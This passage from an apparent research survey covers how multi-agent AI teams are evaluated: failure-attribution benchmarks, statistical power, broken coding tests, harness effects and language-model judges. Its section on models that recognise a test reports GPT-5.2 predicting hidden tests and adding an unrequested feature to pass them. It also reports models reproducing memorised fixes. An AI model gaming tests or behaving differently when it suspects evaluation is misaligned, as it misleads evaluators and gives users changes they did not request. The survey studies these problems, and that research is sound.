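| DCFA | 45.0% | 53.2% | 20.7% | 24.1% |

The best result on the longer traces, from DCFA, is right in only 14 of 58 cases, while ECHO's best is right in 12. DCFA also receives the correct answer to the team's question, which a team wouldn't have in real use. It took about 300 seconds per trace, compared with 31 for ECHO.

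Other methods are hard to rank against it because their tests differ. On the assembled teams, AgentLocate, from *Who Broke the System?* (2026), identified the correct agent 52 to 69% of the time and the correct step 23 to 38% of the time. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to turn the text into numbers, and a smaller program then looks for unusual steps. It reports significantly better results at lower cost than methods that ask a language model for the answer.

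StepFinder gives extra weight to early steps, so its step accuracy may partly reflect where the labeled errors tend to fall. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows that a rule can score well without reading the trace. In one set of simulated retail tasks, always naming the last step was right 96% of the time. Many of these failures were omissions, where the agent never did something it should have done, and the error was labeled at the step where the agent gave up. The study therefore compares each method with the best result from always guessing the first, middle or last step. DCFA's comparison has no such baseline. Random guessing would score roughly 11% on the assembled teams and 2% on Magentic-One, but always guessing the same position might score higher.

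*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that attribution improved when the diagnosing model could see the full execution record, and improved further when it could replay the run. Attribution is therefore less accurate when a team's harness saves only the messages.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a judge identifies failure modes better when it knows the topology, meaning which agents communicate with each other. Their system, MAScope, infers the topology from the messages. It then gives the judge the trace, the topology, the usual frequency of each MAST mode in that topology, and a description of typical failures. They scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 14 modes. On the 851 traces, the correct topology and its accompanying information raised the score of a small GPT model from 0.173 to 0.350. GPT-5.4 gained less, from 0.372 to 0.399.

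MAScope predicts the kind of failure, not the agent or step, so these scores can't be compared with those on Who&When. Some of the gain may come from label frequencies rather than from understanding how the team communicates, because a judge that knows which labels are common in chains can guess better without tracing any messages. However, the method kept 82% of its score on frameworks left out of its preparation, so it did more than memorize patterns specific to particular frameworks.

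### Planted causes

Experimenters can avoid doubtful labels by causing the problem themselves. The main datasets do this in different ways.

| | Who&When | Aegis | AgentChaosBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 184 | 9,533 | 275, of which 25 have no fault |
| Source of the problem | The agents' own mistakes | A model inserts errors into successful runs | A program disturbs tools, messages and other parts |
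| Source of the label | Human judgement | Record of the insertion | Record of the injection |
| Required diagnosis | Agent and step | Agent and kind of error | Kind of fault and location |

*Aegis* uses its thousands of labelled examples to train models for attribution. Several of the trained models matched or beat commercial models ten times their size. A dataset this large would be hard to create by hand, since the Who&When experts took 84 hours to label 184 traces.

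Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Aegis inserts errors into runs that were going well, so they stand out against correct work. In a natural failure, the team may have misunderstood the task from the beginning and made several related mistakes, as the ITBench results suggest. A model trained on planted errors might learn to notice text that doesn't fit its surroundings, but miss a misreading that every agent shares. *Who Broke the System?* tested Aegis on Who&When and found its results unstable across models. This is a reason for caution, though the tests don't show what caused the instability.

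In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted faults in the environment rather than in the agents' reasoning. Their AgentChaosBench has five systems of three to five agents, all running on Qwen3.5-9B, that do jobs such as writing database queries or screening job applicants. The ten fault types include failed and slow tools, corrupted tool output, tasks sent to the wrong agent, and safety checks that let a forbidden request through. Each system ran five inputs under each fault type and with no fault, producing 275 traces (5 systems × 11 conditions × 5 inputs).

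Models diagnosed faults from traces with all signs of the fault injection removed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the correct fault type in 24.8% of cases, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten types. No model located the fault in more than 31% of cases or got both the type and location right in more than 22%.

A bypassed safety check was especially hard to identify because the trace records only that the request passed, and recognizing the fault requires knowing that the check should have blocked it. Showing the model a fault-free run of the same input helped with some faults, such as an oversized response, but not with this one. In practice, a team would rarely have such a run for comparison.

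Knowing which fault was planted also doesn't establish that it caused a failure. Zhang, Li and colleagues verified that each fault left its expected signal, but not that it made the task fail. For example, a tool that answers 15 seconds late may do no harm. The signal can also be unclear: when they delayed a message between agents by 15 seconds, the measured difference from the fault-free run ranged from −3 to +26 seconds, because the receiving agent's working time also varied. Some of these cases may be impossible to diagnose from the trace.

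### From a diagnosis to a repair

DoVer comes closest to testing whether a diagnosis leads to a repair. A separate debugger divides the trace of a failed run into segments, one for each plan the team made, and suggests a cause of failure in each. The debugger then rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction at the point of the suggested failure, restores the saved state and lets the team continue. If the team follows the new instruction and still makes no progress, the suggested cause was probably wrong.

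| Tasks | Edits tested | Runs that succeeded after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench questions | 72 | 17.6% |
| Who&When, GAIA questions | 99 | 17.6% |
| Easier GAIA questions | 63 | 27.5% |
| School mathematics | 198 | 49.0% |

Some of these runs might have succeeded without the edit. The main results include no control in which the team continues from the same point with its original instructions. All 57 Who&When tasks had failed when Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected them, but five succeeded when Ma and colleagues reran them without edits. In the mathematics experiment, the team had solved 91% of the problems on its first attempt, so a second attempt could plausibly have solved many of the rest.

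Ma and colleagues also tried two methods that gave feedback only after the final answer, and neither repaired any of 26 failed GAIA tasks. This suggests that the timing of a correction within the run matters, but DoVer made about 12 attempts at each task, running roughly four edits three times each.

A correct diagnosis may not be enough to fix a failure. On the Who&When tasks, 61% of DoVer's edits were inconclusive, often because an agent couldn't carry out the new instruction. In one case, DoVer told the web agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for this. After people added the tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer could solve three tasks that had been inconclusive.

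DoVer's debugger ran on GPT-4o, the same model as the team, so a team could in principle include a debugger. In the experiment, however, the debugger worked from outside the team on runs already identified as failures, so this was outside intervention rather than self-recovery. The repairs in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment also relied on outside intervention, since they followed messages from the grader.

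None of these benchmarks measures whether a team that diagnoses its own failure correctly is more likely to repair it. Who&When, Aegis and AgentChaosBench score only the diagnosis, while DoVer tests repairs by an outside debugger. Researchers could plant a fault with a known location and give the team a correct diagnosis, a wrong one or none, allowing the same number of further attempts in each case. Comparing the repair rates would show how much a correct diagnosis helps. Further runs in which the team diagnoses the fault itself would show how much of that benefit it can achieve alone.

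## Why these properties are hard to measure reliably

An experiment that gives teams a correct diagnosis, a wrong one or none can show a benefit only if it has enough runs to tell the three repair rates apart. Many published comparisons of agent teams are too small for this. For example, TeamBench's ranking of 27 arrangements changed almost completely when the researchers repeated it.

### How many runs a comparison needs

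On TeamBench's leaderboard, the full team running on Claude Opus 4.7 passed 34 of 90 tasks, or 37.8%. The standard error of a success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of independent runs. Here it is 5.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the team's true rate on tasks of this kind could be from about 28% to 48%. The same model working alone passed 32 tasks, or 35.6%, which is well within that range.

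Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, telling success rates p₁ and p₂ apart takes about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs in each condition. For 35% and 40%, this gives 7.85 × 0.4675 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,470. Large differences need far fewer runs. GPT-5's drop from 48.3% alone to 28.1% in pairs on CooperBench would show up with about 90 runs per condition, and the benchmark has 652 tasks.

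Comparing many teams adds false positives. The 27 TeamBench arrangements form 351 pairs, so even if all were equally good, about 18 pairs would show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores, applies a standard correction across all the pairs, which makes each difference harder to establish.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this noise in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three open-weight models in two harnesses, at two settings each, ten times through all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. With nothing changed between passes, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Some variation remained at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of each word. On one Django task, two temperature-zero runs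 produced the same 93 tokens before one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They then issued different first commands, and only one solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of noise, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine full passes per agent, or 4,500 runs. The formula above gives about 9,000 for a similar difference. Their number is lower because every pass uses the same 500 tasks, which removes the luck of drawing easy or hard ones, but the result then applies only to those 500 tasks.

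Published improvements are often too small to confirm with the number of runs performed. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) looked at nine papers on methods that improve an agent automatically and found a median reported gain of 3.4 points. Confirming a gain of that size would take five independent repetitions of each method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Significance tests don't help if each method has run only once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which single scores from two identical systems appeared significantly different in up to 26% of comparisons.

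### Paired tasks and independent runs

Researchers can save many runs by giving both teams the same tasks and analysing the difference on each task. Tasks that both teams solve, or both fail, contribute nothing to the difference. If d is the share of tasks that exactly one team solves, the sum in square brackets in the power formula becomes d − (p₁ − p₂)². If the teams succeed independently in 35% and 40% of runs, d is 47% and the formula again gives 1,470 tasks. If they tend to fail the same tasks and d is only 15%, about 460 tasks are enough.

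Repeating each task reduces the remaining noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which two models answer the same 198 questions. Answering each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (The paper's calculation subtracts too little for the pairing. Its own inputs give 12.9 and 6.8.) Pairing requires almost nothing extra if researchers plan for it, but they have to publish results for each task because readers can't reconstruct the pairs from two averages.

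A team run counts as one observation however many agents take part, because the members share a plan, files and a result. Suppose teams of ten agents make 100 runs and half the runs succeed. Treating the 1,000 agent results as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, but the correct value is 5. Miller describes the general rule that a group whose results always agree carries as much information as a single result. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the value calculated by treating the questions as independent.

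The same rule covers several errors in one run and several interruptions of one task. Calculating the standard error from whole runs or tasks fixes the problem without new data, but it widens the confidence intervals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

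### Success in every attempt

An average success rate doesn't show whether a team can do the same job every day without supervision. Benchmarks use pass^k for this, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. A team that succeeds in 70% of independent attempts at a task has a pass^5 of 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%. The more common pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the same team's pass@5 is about 99.8%. A team can benefit from a high pass@k only if it can tell which attempt was right.

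To estimate pass^k, researchers run each of N tasks m times, with m at least as large as k, and count the cᵢ successes on task i. The estimate is the average over tasks of

C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If a team solves a task in 7 of 10 runs, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain only successes, so the task contributes 8%. Simply raising 7/10 to the fifth power would give 17% and overstate consistency on average, because seven successes in ten don't prove that the true rate is 70%.

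The average score on a whole benchmark can't be raised to the power k to estimate pass^k either. Bjarnason and colleagues tested an agent running on Devstral 2 that had an average success rate of 63.5%. The fifth power of that is 10%, but the agent's measured pass^5 was 49.1%, because it solved many tasks almost every time and others almost never. Another agent succeeded in 34.4% of attempts and had a pass^5 of 15.5%. Two teams with the same average can therefore differ greatly in how reliably they do a particular job. Measuring this reliability takes at least k runs of every task.

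### Recovery rates and the errors behind them

An agent's recovery rate depends on which errors it makes. Suppose two models face the same 100 situations, 60 with an easy error to make and 40 with a hard one.

| | Errors made | Errors resolved | Recovery rate | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 easy, 40 hard | 54 easy, 4 hard | 58% | 42 |
| Model B | 40 hard | 8 hard | 20% | 32 |

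Model B avoids every easy error and resolves twice as many hard ones as Model A, yet its recovery rate is about a third as high. Similarly, in ReInBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from a larger share of its errors than Kimi K2.5 but left more errors unresolved in total.

Injecting faults doesn't remove the problem if the number of faults depends on the agent. Gupta injects them at random into tool calls, so an agent that makes more calls encounters more faults. If each call has a 17.5% chance of going wrong, an agent that makes five calls encounters at least one fault in 62% of its runs, and one that makes three extra calls to check its work does so in 79%. In Gupta's experiment, the Reflexion agent made more extra calls after each fault than the ReAct agent (1.8 against 1.2) and encountered slightly more faults, so the two agents' recovery rates were measured on different sets of faults.

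Some scores, such as MAS-FIRE's robustness score, count only the tasks a team can solve when there are no faults. These scores can favour a weak team, because they test it on only the easiest tasks. ResMAS's resilience measure can favour weak teams in much the same way.

A better measure is how often teams succeed at the final task when faults are injected. Every team gets the same tasks, and the same fault occurs at the same event, such as the first attempt to run the tests. All runs count, including those where the team finished without triggering the fault, since avoiding a broken tool also helps the user. A second set of runs without faults shows how well the team does the ordinary work. Alternatively, every team can start from the same damaged files, as in Recovery-Bench, though teams are then recovering from another agent's mistakes instead of their own.

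Measuring which team succeeds more often under the fault is practical. At success rates of 35% and 40%, it takes about 1,470 unpaired runs per team. Measuring which team loses less because of the fault takes many more runs, because the result is a difference between two differences. Detecting a five-point gap between the two losses takes about 2,900 runs in each of four conditions (each team with and without the fault), or nearly 12,000 in total. Pairing the runs reduces both numbers.

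### Tests that reject correct work

Even a large experiment gives wrong answers if the grader is wrong. Several of the studies of teams and handoffs used SWE-bench Verified, which had already passed a human review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or 16% of the full benchmark. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

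In 49 tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't specify. One set of tests loads a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the task, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests also check whether two other bugs are fixed.

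A model can pass such tests if it has memorized the original fix. Every model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, it recalled in its reasoning an option from Django's release notes that the tests required but the description omitted.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigating agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of them (27.4% of all 731), and a panel of five engineers per task confirmed 249 (34.1%). A separate audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* puts the share of unsolvable tasks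 at 15 to 24%, but that audit counted a narrower set of defects.

The engineers also named weak tests, which let incomplete repairs pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the benchmark, so it must have passed some broken tasks even if it solved every sound one. Weak tests can explain some of those passes, and so can copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

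Benchmark defects that affect two teams equally mainly make differences between them harder to detect. If no team can pass 30% of the tasks, true success rates of 35% and 40% appear as 24.5% and 28%, and detecting the difference takes about 2,480 runs per team instead of 1,470. Defects distort measures of self-validation more. Suppose a grader rejects 100 submissions, 15 of which are correct, and a Verifier approves 14 of the correct ones and 35 of the 85 wrong ones. The Verifier's measured false-accept rate is 49% (49 of 100), while its true rate is 41% (35 of 85).

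The best remedy is for several engineers to inspect every task after agents have done a first search for problems. The two audits took at least 828 and 1,430 reviews, and neither covered a whole benchmark that thoroughly. Auditing only the tasks that models fail takes fewer reviews, but it misses tests that accept incorrect work. Researchers who store every patch can at least regrade the patches with corrected tests, without paying for new runs.

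### One model in two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's two September 2026 scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can affect results. ARC-AGI-3 is a single-agent benchmark made up of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs in two harnesses, at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
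|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations. With these two aids, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

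An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Careless comparisons across harnesses can therefore exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The two scores came from different harnesses, and Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness that Sol had used.

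The Standard harness lets testers compare models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter is closer to how customers use Astra, so neither is simply the correct one. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings available to every user, provided the tester reports them and their cost, but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark.

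Tests of teams have the same problem. If a harness deletes old messages, a lone agent with one long conversation may lose more of them than three agents with short ones, and the team will seem to coordinate well. A harness that restarts each member without its earlier reasoning would make handoffs look worse than they need to be. The effect of a harness can also vary with the model. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the ranking of several coding agents reversed when they ran on a different model, and one agent gained more than twice as much from a model upgrade as the others did.

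The best available remedy is to run every team and every single agent once in a common harness and once in the harness its developer recommends, and to publish the settings of both. This doubles the number of runs. ARC Prize's tests of Astra in 12 combinations of harness and reasoning effort cost about $358,500 in total, so a smaller laboratory would have to test at one level of effort and on fewer tasks.

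### Language models as judges of coordination

Tests can check whether a repair works, but many benchmarks, including MultiAgentBench, rely on a language model to judge how well agents worked together. Messages that only sound cooperative may mislead both the model and the people who check its ratings.

OpenAI's second audit indirectly compares models' judgements with people's. When the agents assigned a defect to a category, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The engineers could consult the agents' analysis after forming a first opinion, which may have raised the overlap. The agents could also run the tests and inspect the code, and it is easier to establish that a test requires a name the task never mentions than that teamwork was poor.

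A judge with known errors is still usable. Let q be the share of runs that it marks as badly coordinated, s the share of truly bad runs that it marks, and f the share of good runs that it marks by mistake. The true share of bad runs is then

(q − f) / (s − f).

If a judge marks 30% of runs as bad, catching 80% of the bad runs and wrongly marking 15% of the good ones, the true share of bad runs is (0.30 − 0.15)/(0.80 − 0.15) ≈ 23%. People have to read a sample of runs to estimate those two rates. In a sample of 100, only about 23 runs would be bad, so the judge's true catch rate could be from about 64% to 96%, and the corrected share of bad runs from about 19% to 31%. The judge may also be harsher on one model's style than on another's, in which case each team needs its own sample.

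Calibration doesn't help if the human readers are misled too. Another check is to edit finished traces and have the judge score them again. The score should stay the same if the messages become more polite but the actions don't change, and it should fall if an edit that an agent promised is removed from the code. This requires careful editing and more calls to the judge, but no new team runs. Avoiding a judge altogether is better where possible. Gupta checks the final state of a simulated system, CoCoBench counts events such as collisions, and CooperBench measures what changes when agents can't send messages. These measures are more objective but cover fewer aspects of coordination.

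### Planted faults and natural ones

Injected faults make comparisons fair, but they may not resemble those in real work. For example, Xia and colleagues planted conflicts in Django that broke almost every run, while real changes hardly ever conflicted.

The design of the fault-injection program also affects which skills a benchmark rewards. When Gupta's program simulates a timeout, it returns an error message without calling the tool, so the agent can safely retry. After a real timeout, the action may already have happened, so an agent that always retries would do well in the simulation but could do harm in practice by repeating the action. Gupta's program also draws faults at random, separately for each call. A real outage may disable several tools for several minutes, which makes both retrying and switching tools less useful.

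The best remedy is to weight the results by how often each fault appears in records of deployed agents. Suppose that 95% of ordinary runs have no fault and succeed 60% of the time, 4% have a brief timeout and succeed 55% of the time, and 1% receive wrong data unnoticed and succeed 10% of the time. Overall success is then 0.95 × 60% + 0.04 × 55% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 59%. A benchmark that gave the three cases equal weight would report 42%. The separate rates still matter because an unnoticed error may do far more damage than a timeout.

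Companies that run agents hold most of these records, which may contain private data. Somebody also has to label the faults, which was slow even for the small Who&When collection. Public complaints like those behind MCP-Injector's mixture are easier to obtain but probably include too few brief faults. It would take less work to collect a few hundred natural failures and check whether the teams that do best on planted faults also do best on the natural ones.

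### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it identifies a task as a likely test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while working on the Django task, wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior". It then added the option it predicted the tests would require, so an ordinary user would have received a feature they hadn't requested.

Suspicion could raise scores for self-validation and recovery in particular, because an agent that expects a trap has a reason to check. In ToolMaze, success rates rose greatly when agents were warned that tools might fail. An agent that infers that its tools are likely to fail might improve as much, and the benchmark would then overstate how well the agent handles unexpected faults.

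New, private tasks prevent a model from recalling memorized answers, but the situation can still look artificial. Faults should appear in believable places, with messages the real tool would produce. They can be common across the experiment, because an agent without memory of earlier runs encounters only the faults in its own. Researchers can also test whether a separate model can distinguish test traces from those of real work. If it does no better than guessing, the tested agents probably had few clues that they were being tested, although a more capable agent might detect something the separate model missed.

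OpenAI says that private tasks written by experts and graded by trained reviewers are resource-intensive, and realistic tasks usually take longer to run. Searching the agents' recorded reasoning for mentions of a test takes little effort, but an agent can suspect it is being tested without writing that down.

### Retries and restarts

A harness that retries failed calls can hide temporary faults from the team. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of failing and the harness silently retries up to twice, the agent sees only 0.1% of calls fail.

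The harness should therefore record every retry, with its cause and result, as an event in the trace. Zhang has published a machine-readable format for replayable team traces, along with a program that checks whether a trace follows it. Recording retries takes little effort, but it doesn't show what the agents would have done without them. To find out, researchers have to repeat some runs with retries switched off, which adds another condition to the experiment.

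Researchers can also unintentionally raise a team's score by rerunning or discarding runs that crashed. Suppose a team succeeds in 50 of 100 runs and 20 of its failures are crashes. If researchers rerun those 20 and half succeed, the score rises to 60%. If they discard the crashes, it rises to 62.5%. Both figures overstate how often the team succeeds without human intervention.

Some restarts are justified, because the test equipment itself can be faulty. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, reports that it found and corrected problems in its testing software, and it documents its hardware because infrastructure can affect scores. A fair rule is to decide before the experiment which faults count as equipment faults, and to rerun every team on each affected task, including the teams that passed. This takes more runs than repeating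 only the failures, but it avoids giving only the unsuccessful teams a second chance.
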